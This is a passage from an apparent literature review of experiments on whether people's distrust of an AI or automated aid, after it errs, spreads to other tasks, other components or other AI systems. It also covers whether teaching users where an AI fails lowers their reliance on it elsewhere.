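The group that saw five errors earned less than the control group mostly because it bet more cautiously. Someone who bets b cents and judges correctly with probability a earns an average of b × (2a − 1) cents per question, provided the size of the bet doesn't depend on whether the judgment is correct. By this formula, late in the game the group that saw five errors earned about 4.2 cents per question and the control group about 5.7. If the first group had bet as much as the control group, it would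 have earned about 5.4 cents, which closes four-fifths of the gap. The game took under seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether such caution lasts for days or weeks.

To find out whether distrust spreads, Dhuliawala and colleagues had another 62 people answer a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, each labelled by type. For half of them, the confidently wrong answers came only in mathematics, and for the other half only in trivia. People distinguished between the two types, but more than half of the fall in bets carried over: bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the unaffected type, a spillover ratio of 0.56.

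Some of this carry-over was reasonable. Both kinds of answer came with the same confidence score, so a participant who saw it fail badly in mathematics had reason to doubt it in trivia, at least until they saw more trivia answers. After the burst of errors, the system returned to normal in both subjects. People might treat an AI with a lasting weakness differently, because they would have more time to learn where the weakness lies but also more failures to remember.

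A bet also differs from a reliance rate because it measures how sure people are of their own judgment about the answer, so someone certain that the system is wrong can bet the full 10 cents against it. People can also accept an AI's answers as often as before while betting less on each. If they follow the AI whenever they think it more likely to be right than they are, a fall of half a cent would change their decision only in close cases. The participants also had no answers of their own to use instead, since the facts were invented. The ratio of 0.56 therefore measures how trust spread, and it can't be compared directly with the limit of 0.375 above which teaching the ranger would do more harm than good.

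### Good experience spreads too

Biswas and colleagues tracked people's beliefs about an AI as they moved between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

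People carried over 3 to 4 points in every 10 from the previous task. This carryover faded slowly because they revised their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

Both good and bad experiences with an AI carry over to the next task, so the order of tasks can affect whether a person relies on it too much or too little. Suppose one person finishes a task believing that the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes believing it is right 40% of the time. The first should start the next task with an estimate 13 to 18 points higher than the second's. If that task is grammar checking, where the AI is usually wrong, the good experience encourages overreliance. For a person who goes from grammar checking to images, the bad experience encourages underreliance on an AI that is right nine times in ten at the new task.

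Part of the link between one task and the next may exist because some people are optimistic about machines in general. They would end one task and begin the next with high estimates even if nothing carried over. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began tasks with estimates about 8 points higher. The statistical model allowed for lasting differences between people, but the data included only two changes of task per person.

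The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that experience carries over from one task to the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next one, and optimism can't explain that because the task order was random. Once the analysis included people's estimates from the previous task, actual accuracy did not improve the prediction. This fits the idea that accuracy in one task affects expectations for the next through people's impression of the AI.

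The effect on reliance is probably modest. If two people end a task with estimates 50 points apart, they should begin the next 15 to 20 points apart. Given how strongly people's estimates are linked to their choices to delegate, that difference would change the chance of delegating by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points for someone who would otherwise delegate about half the time. The gap should then shrink as both people see how the AI does on the new task.

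An earlier study by the same team, *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), found a similar pattern with a working AI writing assistant. Thirty-two bilingual people in writing-related jobs were asked to write two advertisements for a wildlife charity, one in English and one in Spanish. The assistant followed instructions better and wrote more persuasively in English than in Spanish. People who began in Spanish later used it less for English than those who began in English. There was also some evidence that starting in English led people to use it more for Spanish.

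Growing tired of the assistant could explain the first result but not the second, since it would lower use in the later task whichever language came first. With only 16 people in each order, though, the size of either effect is very uncertain. Differences in how writers used the assistant also had no detectable effect on how persuasive the advertisements were when other people read them and decided how much to donate.

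### When the AI is strong where people are weak

Erlei and colleagues measured reliance directly, as the share of predictions people handed to an AI. In their experiment, 611 people played a farmer who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the day's sunshine, temperature and wind. They received a hint for the easy crop, to focus on wind and ignore temperature, but had to work out for themselves how the weather affected the hard crop's water needs.

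Participants saw 20 examples of the AI's predictions and errors for both crops, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the rounds that counted, they made a prediction for each crop and chose whether to submit their own or the AI's, which they couldn't see. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, while for others it did this for only one crop and made large systematic errors on the other.

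Because the examples covered both crops, participants had direct evidence of how good the AI was at each. They had much less reason than the players of the betting game to let errors on one crop affect their use of the AI on the other. The experimenters ran the comparison in two settings, one where each crop's water needs varied randomly by a small amount every time and one where they varied rarely but by a lot:

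| Crop delegated to an AI that predicted it well | Random variation in water needs | Delegation when the AI was also accurate on the other crop | Delegation when the AI erred on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large and rare | 71% | 82% |

After errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop to the AI less often, by 11 points in both settings. In the setting with small, constant variation, they also lost confidence in the AI's predictions for the easy crop. In the setting with large, rare variation, they delegated less even though their estimates of its accuracy on that crop did not change significantly. Correcting people's beliefs about where an AI is accurate may therefore not be enough to restore their reliance on it.

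The 11-point fall in delegation did limited damage to accuracy. On the easy crop, participants' own predictions were off by 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by about 3. If the people who stopped delegating were typical forecasters, the fall added 0.6 or 0.7 units to the average error. They may have been better than typical, in which case the increase was smaller. Participants made about half of the easy-crop predictions themselves even when the AI was as good as possible on both crops, so most of the underreliance on the easy crop was not caused by errors on the other crop.

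Errors on the easy crop did not, however, clearly reduce delegation of the hard crop. In one setting, delegation fell from 78% to 73%, which was not statistically significant, and in the other it rose by 11 points. The experimenters had not expected the rise, and it appeared only where the AI's errors on the easy crop were moderate and steady, so it may depend on details of the design.

The same participants still rated the AI as a whole lower on reliability and trust than people whose AI was accurate on both crops. An experimenter with only these overall ratings would have reported a global loss of trust, even though participants were using the AI more for the task it did well.

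An AI is often most useful when it is strong where its user is weak, so it is encouraging that errors elsewhere did not make people stop using it. *Mind the Gap!* summarizes a less encouraging study by Pareek and colleagues, in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI's help. Their trust in the AI on unfamiliar items depended on how well it had done on familiar ones. This makes sense if people can check the AI only on familiar items, but it also means that an AI could lose trust on the items where people most need help. The farmers in the irrigation experiment had seen the AI's record on the hard crop, which may be why they kept using it despite its errors on the easy crop.

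### When people don't find out about the errors

Errors on one kind of task can't lower reliance on other kinds if people never notice the errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people detect a bad adviser in conversation. Students first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the experimenters had the model argue for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some of the experiments, the right answer half the time. In the fifth, they had it disagree with every student and recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

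One of the experiments, with 420 students, made the last question especially demanding for the model. It was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched was making a mistake. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. (A further group received one-line hints instead of conversations.) Among those who had conversations, the share who switched was:

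| | The model had been right four times | The model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

A record of errors cut reliance by more than two-thirds when students received feedback, but made no significant difference when they didn't. An experiment with 128 other students, none of whom received feedback, gave the same result on questions they were unsure about: 90% switched to the model's answer after it had given four right answers, and 89% after four wrong ones. Yet these students rated the consistently wrong model as making more mistakes than the consistently right one.

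Reliance also tended to start high and fall as people noticed errors, rather than start low and grow with good results. In another experiment, students followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, the opposite of what algorithm aversion would suggest. A good record also increased reliance on the models more than on the human advisers.

Jones and colleagues varied the accuracy of the assistant as a whole, so their experiments had no failure region and can't show whether distrust would have stayed within one. They do suggest that laboratory studies may overstate how often ordinary use causes spillover. Participants in the betting game and the three-task experiment saw the correct answer after every question, and those in the irrigation experiment did throughout practice. People who ask an AI about their diet or career may wait months to learn whether it was right,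 if they ever do. They are less likely to cut back on using the AI for tasks it does well, but they also have little chance of learning where it fails.

People who knew about the errors didn't always stop relying on the model. In an experiment with 123 students who received feedback, the last question was one they were unsure about. After four wrong answers from the model, 61% still switched to its answer, although about 40% would have done so by chance. When the last question was the one they were surest about, only 21% switched. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they fit the irrigation results, where errors elsewhere reduced delegation only for the crop people could predict fairly well themselves. In the three-task experiment, people who were more confident in their own ability also delegated less, even when they thought the AI was equally accurate.

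Spillover may therefore be greatest on tasks that people feel able to do alone. They lose little by giving up the AI's help if they are right about their ability, but if they overrate themselves, as the ranger might in daylight, they will be less accurate than the AI would have been.

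## Does one faulty component or one faulty AI lower trust in the others?

One machine's errors often lower people's trust in other machines that have made none. Most of the evidence comes from students who supervised simulated instruments or drones, and from people who imagined a fault on a flight or in a rental car. The main exception is a study of 13 experienced fighter pilots, whose trust in working drones did not fall noticeably when another drone was faulty. People who read that one AI has failed also expect other AIs to fail, and they generalize less when a person fails.

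Distrust is harder to justify when it spreads between separate machines than when it spreads between tasks done by one AI. Suppose the ranger had two classifiers from different makers, one for daylight photographs and one for night ones. The night classifier's errors would be poor evidence about the daylight classifier unless the two shared something, such as training photographs or a camera with a dirty lens.

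### System-wide and component-specific trust

Researchers distinguish two ways of trusting a group of automated aids. In component-specific trust, a person judges each aid by its own record, while in system-wide trust, they treat the aids as one unit with one level of reliability.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two ideas against each other and concluded that people formed a single estimate for the whole system, which would be a spillover ratio of 1. Later researchers have used the term "system-wide trust" more loosely. Lopez and colleagues apply it to any loss of trust in a sound component, so a ratio of 0.1 would qualify. A finding of system-wide trust therefore shows that distrust spread, but not how much.

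Treating several aids as a unit is sometimes the right policy. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while every subsystem works. Its operator may be right to stop using them all when one becomes unreliable.

### Students with gauges and drones

Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid to detect failures, and people could follow its advice or ignore it. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. People treated a perfectly reliable aid as less reliable when it appeared beside an unreliable one. Keller and Rice also published this result in a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), and later experiments set out to extend it.

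With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. People were also busy with the tracking task, so they may have lost track of which aid had erred. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the tracking task. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) reports that people still showed system-wide trust, even when they had accurate and detailed information about each aid. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance. But how often they agreed with each aid still pointed largely to system-wide trust, even though people who knew that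 an aid was always right had little reason to judge it by the others.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tested eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were perfect. They found that distrust spread from the faulty aid to the perfect ones. If people simply averaged the aids' reliabilities, one bad aid should matter less in a larger group. They would mark down each perfect aid by less than four points here, compared with 12.5 points for a perfect aid paired with one that is right 75% of the time. Distrust spread more when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed real failures, which averaging can't explain because the aid was 70% reliable in both cases. False alarms may do more damage because they call for a response, whereas a person watching eight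 gauges can easily overlook a miss.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes a more realistic test for the US Air Force. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets and identified the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. Students could accept an identification immediately or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one of the four was right only 70% of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, and the rest got neither.

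Without the information, students who had a faulty drone gave all four drones similar trust ratings. They may not have known which drone was at fault, so this isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Students who had the information gave ratings that matched the drones' reliability better, but the faulty drone still lowered their performance with the others. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) appear to report the same experiment in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. They add that one faulty drone led informed students to check photographs more often and for longer, and to rate the other drones as less trustworthy. This is hard to defend as sensible caution, because both the stated accuracy and the feedback showed students that the other drones made no mistakes.

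*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment. People monitored two drones on their way to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared a drone that was 60% reliable with one that was 90% reliable, and false alarms with misses. When a low-reliability drone was present, people trusted a perfectly reliable one less and used it less.

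But a change in trust can spread without a change in use. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half it worked only 60% of the time in one room. Students who had one assistant for the whole house changed their trust ratings for every room, unlike those who had a separate assistant in each room. Both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room. No group had automation that worked perfectly throughout, so some of the change in ratings may have come from practice or boredom. The result for use is reassuring, although a light set to the wrong level does much less harm than a misidentified target.

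### Passengers who imagined a fault

Winter and colleagues studied passengers, who depend on equipment they don't operate. They asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screens, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

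Average trust in the five devices was roughly 0.6 standard deviations lower after the fault. The fault accounted for 9% of the variation in people's average ratings (partial eta squared of 0.09). Trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, so the spillover ratio was close to 1.

In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016), Rice, Winter and colleagues gave the same scenario to 94 Americans and asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. The effects on average trust were much larger this time, at about 1.5 standard deviations for the plane and 1.4 for the car (partial eta squared of 0.37 and 0.33).

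Those averages exaggerate the spillover because they include the device that failed. If trust had fallen by four points for the masks and not at all for the other devices, the average would still have dropped by 0.8 points. The fall also varied widely between devices in both American samples (partial eta squared of 0.29 and 0.30), most likely because people lost far more trust in the failed device than in the others. Rice and colleagues report that distrust spread to the other devices, but the spillover ratio was probably well below the European one.

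A passenger could reasonably trust the landing gear a little less after the oxygen masks drop by mistake, because the mistake might be a sign that the airline neglects maintenance. Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to connect the masks with the other devices, but the passengers knew nothing about those devices except that they were on the same plane.

Rice and colleagues also found that people who reported stronger negative feelings when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that still worked. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation on the plane and 18% in the car. Age, gender, income, education and experience with automation did not predict the loss of trust. The researchers suggest that system-wide trust may therefore be partly emotional. But people reported their feelings after reading about the fault, so the scenario may have affected both those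 reports and their trust ratings.

### The fighter pilots

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons, Mator and colleagues in an immersive cockpit simulator. Thirteen active and retired US fighter pilots each flew six scenarios with four drones at a time. They watched the drones for errors, reported odd behavior and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included one faulty drone, so each pilot saw 4 faulty drones, 12 sound drones in the same scenarios and 8 sound drones in the two scenarios without a fault.

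A faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the fault-free drones beside it. The pilots evidently noticed the faults, because they reported a higher workload with the faulty drones.

A rough calculation shows how much spillover a study of 13 pilots could miss. It reduces each pilot's ratings to one number, the difference between trust in sound drones with and without a faulty one nearby. If the true average difference were half a standard deviation, usually called a medium effect, the study would have only about a 38% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations. Even if the observed difference had been exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. The result is good evidence against a large and consistent loss of trust among pilots like these,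 but it can't rule out a moderate one. Lyons also stressed the small sample and the need to repeat the study elsewhere.

If the difference between pilots and students is real, expertise is an obvious explanation, because pilots spend years learning to identify a faulty instrument while continuing to use the rest. But the study also differed from the student experiments in its realism and its task. The pilots had to compare the drones to choose one for the strike, which may have encouraged them to judge each drone separately. A student with eight gauges can follow or ignore each aid without comparing it with the others.

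Familiarity with military aircraft could also have helped, by giving the pilots a better sense of which behavior was abnormal. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no detectable difference, which surprised Lyons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test students in the same simulator or pilots with the gauges.

Other evidence suggests that neither realism nor expertise is the whole explanation. Distrust still spread in Shaw's drone task, which was a desktop program but more realistic than the gauge tasks. The students in the smart-home experiment were not experts, yet they reduced their use of only the faulty component.

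### When one AI fails, do people expect others to fail?

Gauges on one panel or drones in one group belong to the same system, but *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether distrust spreads between algorithms used by different organizations. In 13 studies, 3,724 participants read about an algorithm or a person whose mistakes had harmed members of the public. In the first study, either an algorithm or a person employed by the state of Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, in Kentucky was to miscalculate, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

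People consistently expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. The table gives the results of seven of the studies, with each difference also expressed in standard deviations:

| Work that had gone wrong | Participants | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
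| Social security payments | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Detecting benefit fraud | 202 people in technology fields | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to families | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse | 200 people | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

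A difference of 0.35 standard deviations is modest. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. With a difference of 0.99 standard deviations, that would happen about 76% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to see members of groups they don't belong to as alike, since AIs are such a group for everyone. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as 0.96 standard deviations more similar to one another than people in the same job are. In a statistical model, this perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no detectable difference.

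Another study tested the explanation by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's likelihood of error at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this. The 4.64 rating was not significantly different from the 4.45 rating for another person. If people had simply disliked algorithms, they should have expected more errors from the algorithm than from the person in both conditions.

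That comparison is important because the studies had no group that read about no failure, so a high rating for the second algorithm could partly reflect what people already thought of algorithms. Several studies told all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, but did not give separate rates for algorithms and people. The message about contractors gives better evidence that the failure itself carried over. It doesn't rule out that people still held the first algorithm's failure against the second to some extent.

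The difference also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Participants rated the likelihood of a wrong decision at 4.30 in this case, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. Longoni and colleagues take this to mean that human oversight stops the transfer. But participants may simply have expected the person to catch some of the algorithm's errors, and may have trusted the algorithm itself no more than before. In another study, the difference was statistically detectable only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology, where the average score was 3.41.

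In three studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for public services that used an algorithm. Their willingness was 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations lower than that of people who read about a human failure and a service run by a person. The expectation of further errors accounted for only about 25% to 30% of this reluctance. Much of the rest may have come from other objections to having an algorithm decide. Participants reported what they would do if they needed the service, so their actual behavior could differ.

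Whether people are wrong to generalize this way depends on how similar the algorithms are. Longoni and colleagues think they are unlikely to be similar because government agencies build their own systems or hire different contractors. But if two agencies had bought the same program, its failure at one would be strong evidence of how it would perform at the other. Even an unrelated program's failure can suggest that the task is hard for algorithms in general.

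Moral judgments spread between AIs as well. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis first found that an assistant's immoral behavior affected people's views of assistants of that kind in general, about equally for chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. After an AI's wrongdoing, people still judged AIs in general more harshly, but a human's wrongdoing no longer affected their views of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike, which agrees with the explanation of algorithmic transference. But people may consider an AI accurate even if they think it immoral, so these results are only indirect evidence about reliance.

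Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) suggest a different explanation in *One Bad Apple*, and they designed a survey experiment to examine it. In their account, seeing one algorithm perform poorly lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which makes them averse to unrelated algorithms. If they are right, telling people that algorithms differ might not be enough to prevent the aversion, because a person could accept that two algorithms have nothing in common and still have lost confidence in working with either.

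### From separate machines to failure regions in one model

Longoni and colleagues' studies of benefit calculations changed the AI but kept the task the same, so they didn't test whether people who see an AI fail on one kind of case trust it less on other kinds. A ranger who sees one classifier fail at night might conclude that every classifier fails at night but still trust all of them by day. That would be algorithmic transference with no spillover outside the failure region. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much trust the ranger would lose in the classifier's daylight work.

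The gauge and drone experiments have a similar limit, since the working aids did the same job as the faulty one. The airline scenario comes closer because masks and landing gear do different jobs, but they are also different devices.

There are reasons to expect distrust to spread more within a single model than between machines. A model's answers all come from the same program, so one failure is better evidence about the rest, and Muir and Moray's operators spread their distrust within a component but not beyond it. Separate devices are also easier to tell apart than the cases a single model handles well and badly. The students always knew which gauge they were looking at, but the ranger has to decide whether a photograph taken at dusk belongs with the night ones.

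However, a failure region can come with an obvious reason for the errors. The ranger can attribute a classifier's failures at night to darkness, and so has no reason to doubt it at noon. A student who sees an aid misread a gauge has no such explanation and may wonder whether the neighboring aid has the same fault.

The message that removed the difference between algorithms and people would not work for the ranger. It would have to say that different contractors built the day and night classifiers, which is false because there is only one classifier. The pilots' result doesn't transfer easily either. They kept trusting working drones after another drone had failed, but they might not have trusted a drone in clear weather after watching that same drone fail in fog.

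## Does teaching users where an AI errs make them underuse it elsewhere?

Experiments have not clearly shown that teaching users where an AI errs makes them underuse it elsewhere. In one, people followed an AI's good advice less often after a lesson that showed its mistakes, but the lesson did not say where the AI tended to fail and may not have caused the drop. In experiments that did describe where an AI was weak, people seem to have used it elsewhere about as much as before, or slightly more. But most of these studies did not separate reliance where the AI was weak from reliance elsewhere, and all of them could have missed a modest drop.

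### A lesson that exposed an AI's mistakes

The fall in reliance comes from the fake-review experiment by He and colleagues. Between the two sets of ten reviews, 177 of the 234 participants had a lesson on eight more. They saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and said whether the verdict was right before learning the answer. The other 57, the control group, got no feedback.

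He and colleagues expected the lesson to make people better at telling good advice from bad. Most measures got worse instead. The table shows them for everyone who had the lesson and for the 58 people who saw all the AI's wrong verdicts first:

| | Everyone taught, before | Everyone taught, after | Wrong verdicts first, before | Wrong verdicts first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
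| Switched when the AI's answer was right (RAIR) | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

Participants would have been right 80% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Their accuracy was 13 points below that before the lesson on where the AI errs, and 17 points below it afterward. Even before the lesson, they rejected 62% of the advice that would have corrected them, so the lesson can't explain most of their underreliance.

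The decline in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. He and colleagues used one-sided tests for improvement, so a p-value near 1 points to a decline. Testing for a decline instead gives p-values of about 0.002 for accuracy, 0.02 for RAIR and 0.05 for switching. Only the drop in accuracy meets their threshold of 0.017, which accounts for testing several hypotheses.

It is much less certain that the lesson caused the decline. The control group's changes were not reliably different, although the study had too few participants to reliably detect anything smaller than a moderate difference. The drop in RSR is also odd, because people who trust an AI less should find it easier to resist its wrong advice. Tiredness could have made people worse at both kinds of decision, since the study took them 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. But RSR is also a noisy measure, because the AI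 was wrong only twice in each set of ten.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed either. After each set of ten reviews, they estimated how many times the AI had been right. The average among those who had the lesson went from 6.0 to 5.9, when the true figure was 8. The published averages imply that the control group's estimate rose slightly, from about 5.3 to 5.5. If the lesson did reduce reliance, it did so without making people think the AI was much less accurate.

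RAIR fell most among people who saw the wrong verdicts first, and He and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression did particular damage. However, their direct comparison of the orders found no significant difference. The group that saw the wrong verdicts first also began unusually high. The other taught groups fell from roughly 36% to 30%, and all the taught groups finished at about the same level. Because He and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, the higher starting point was probably luck, and the larger fall may be only a return to normal.

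Even if the lesson did lower reliance on the AI, that would not be evidence of spillover, because people had no specific area of failure, such as short reviews, to which they could limit their distrust.

### Why extra failures make an AI look worse than it is

Half of the AI's verdicts in the lesson were wrong, compared with a fifth in the reviews before and after it. He and colleagues chose this mix to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses equally, but it made the AI seem less reliable than it was in the reviews.

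Suppose someone believes, roughly as the participants did, that the AI is right 60% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had checked ten reviews and found six right. Seeing four right verdicts and four wrong ones would lower their estimate to 10 out of 18, or 56%. Eight reviews with the AI's usual accuracy would include six or seven right verdicts and raise the estimate to about 69%. The participants began by underrating the AI, so a lesson with a typical mix of right and wrong verdicts might have increased their trust.

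The same thing can happen when every example in a lesson is genuine and the failure region is real. Suppose the ranger forms a single estimate of the classifier's accuracy from the photographs in a lesson. If a fifth of them were taken at night, as in ordinary use, the ranger correctly estimates 80%. If half of them were, the classifier's 90% accuracy by day and 40% at night average to 65%, below the ranger's own 70%. The ranger would give up the classifier completely if more than 40% of the photographs were taken at night.

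Teachers have a practical reason to include extra failures. Night failures make up 12% of the photographs the classifier handles, so the ranger would have to look through about 42 ordinary photographs to see five such failures. If night photographs were 5% of the total, it would take about 167. A short lesson about a rare weakness therefore has to show it more often than it occurs, and this distortion grows as the weakness gets rarer.

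A ranger who keeps separate estimates for day and night avoids the problem, as long as the examples from each are typical. Extra night photographs then only make the night estimate more precise. The risk is greatest for people who can't tell which kind of case they are looking at or don't know that there are two kinds, as in the fake-review experiment.

### Notes on the cases where an AI is weak

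In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short notes that told people where an AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notes appeared beside the relevant cases during the work, so people didn't have to remember which kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong or judge whether a case was one of them. The absence of a note implied that the AI handled that case well.

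The experiment had 225 participants, divided among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, another had an AI's answers, and a third had both the answers and the notes. Everyone labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 30% of the other 10, which came from two groups where it was weak. In the review task, these groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

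Cabrera and colleagues reported accuracy but did not measure reliance directly. The sizes in this table are the midpoints of their confidence intervals:

| Task | Ordinary items | Items in the weak groups | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 13.5 points above working alone with the AI, 20.5 points with the AI and notes | No significant differences | 14 points above working alone with the AI and notes; no significant gain with the AI only |
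| Satellite images | 4.5 points above working alone with the AI, 5.5 points with the AI and notes | No significant differences | No significant differences |
| Birds | Significantly above working alone, both with the AI and with the AI and notes | The AI's answers lowered accuracy on woodpeckers and the notes restored it; no significant differences on wrens | 8 points above working alone with the AI and notes; no significant gain with the AI only |

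Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the notes led people to rely on the AI more on the ordinary items, but the evidence for this is thin. On those items, people with the AI and notes did not differ significantly from people with only the AI in the fake-review or bird task, and the researchers reported no significant difference for the satellite images. In the fake-review task, the group with notes was about 7 points more accurate on ordinary items, but the uncertainty is roughly 10 points in either direction.

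The result is better evidence against a large spillover than against a small one. At the unfavorable end of that range, the notes would have reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews by 3 or 4 points, about a quarter of the 13.5 points the AI had added. A complete loss of trust would have removed the whole gain. The satellite task provides much less evidence about reliance because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so ignoring the AI on ordinary images would have lowered their accuracy by only about 5 points.

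The notes also show that people need to know what to do instead of following an AI. They helped with the woodpeckers, which people could tell apart on their own, but didn't clearly help with short or excited reviews, probably because people who doubted the AI's verdict had little other basis for judging. When people lack an alternative, teaching them where the AI fails brings little gain there to offset any loss elsewhere.

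The fake-review group took time to benefit from the notes. Its members started at about the same accuracy as people who had only the AI, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, or 18 points over the whole task. A test on the first few cases after a lesson could therefore miss some of the lesson's effect.

### Lessons that people drew from examples

In ordinary use, an AI's weaknesses may not be labeled, and people may have to recognize them from what they learned earlier. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested a lesson in recognizing such weaknesses. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The passages covered eleven topics, such as plants, films, politics and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

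The lesson had nine questions, each on a different topic. After answering each question, people saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two more examples and a list of words typical of the topic, and wrote a rule, which stayed on the screen during the test. Half of the 50 people in this group wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was bad at questions about plants. The others wrote rules that were too narrow, too complicated or irrelevant.

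Two other groups of 50 took the same test. One had a simpler lesson, with highlighted words but no contrasting examples or word lists. The other had no lesson but, unlike the taught groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The AI was right on 7 of each person's 15 questions and wrong on 8.

Mozannar and colleagues didn't report reliance separately for the topics on which the AI was right and wrong, but it can be worked out from their scores. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. The AI alone scored 46.7, which is exactly 7 out of 15, so its wrong answers must have scored zero. The average score on the questions that people handed over is therefore the share on which the AI was right. Combined with how often people handed questions over, this gives:

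| Group | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson, AI's answers visible | 61% | 39% |
| Full lesson | 60% | 51% |
| Full lesson, accurate rules | 61% | 47% |
| Full lesson, other rules | 63% | 55% |
| Simpler lesson | 47% | 44% |

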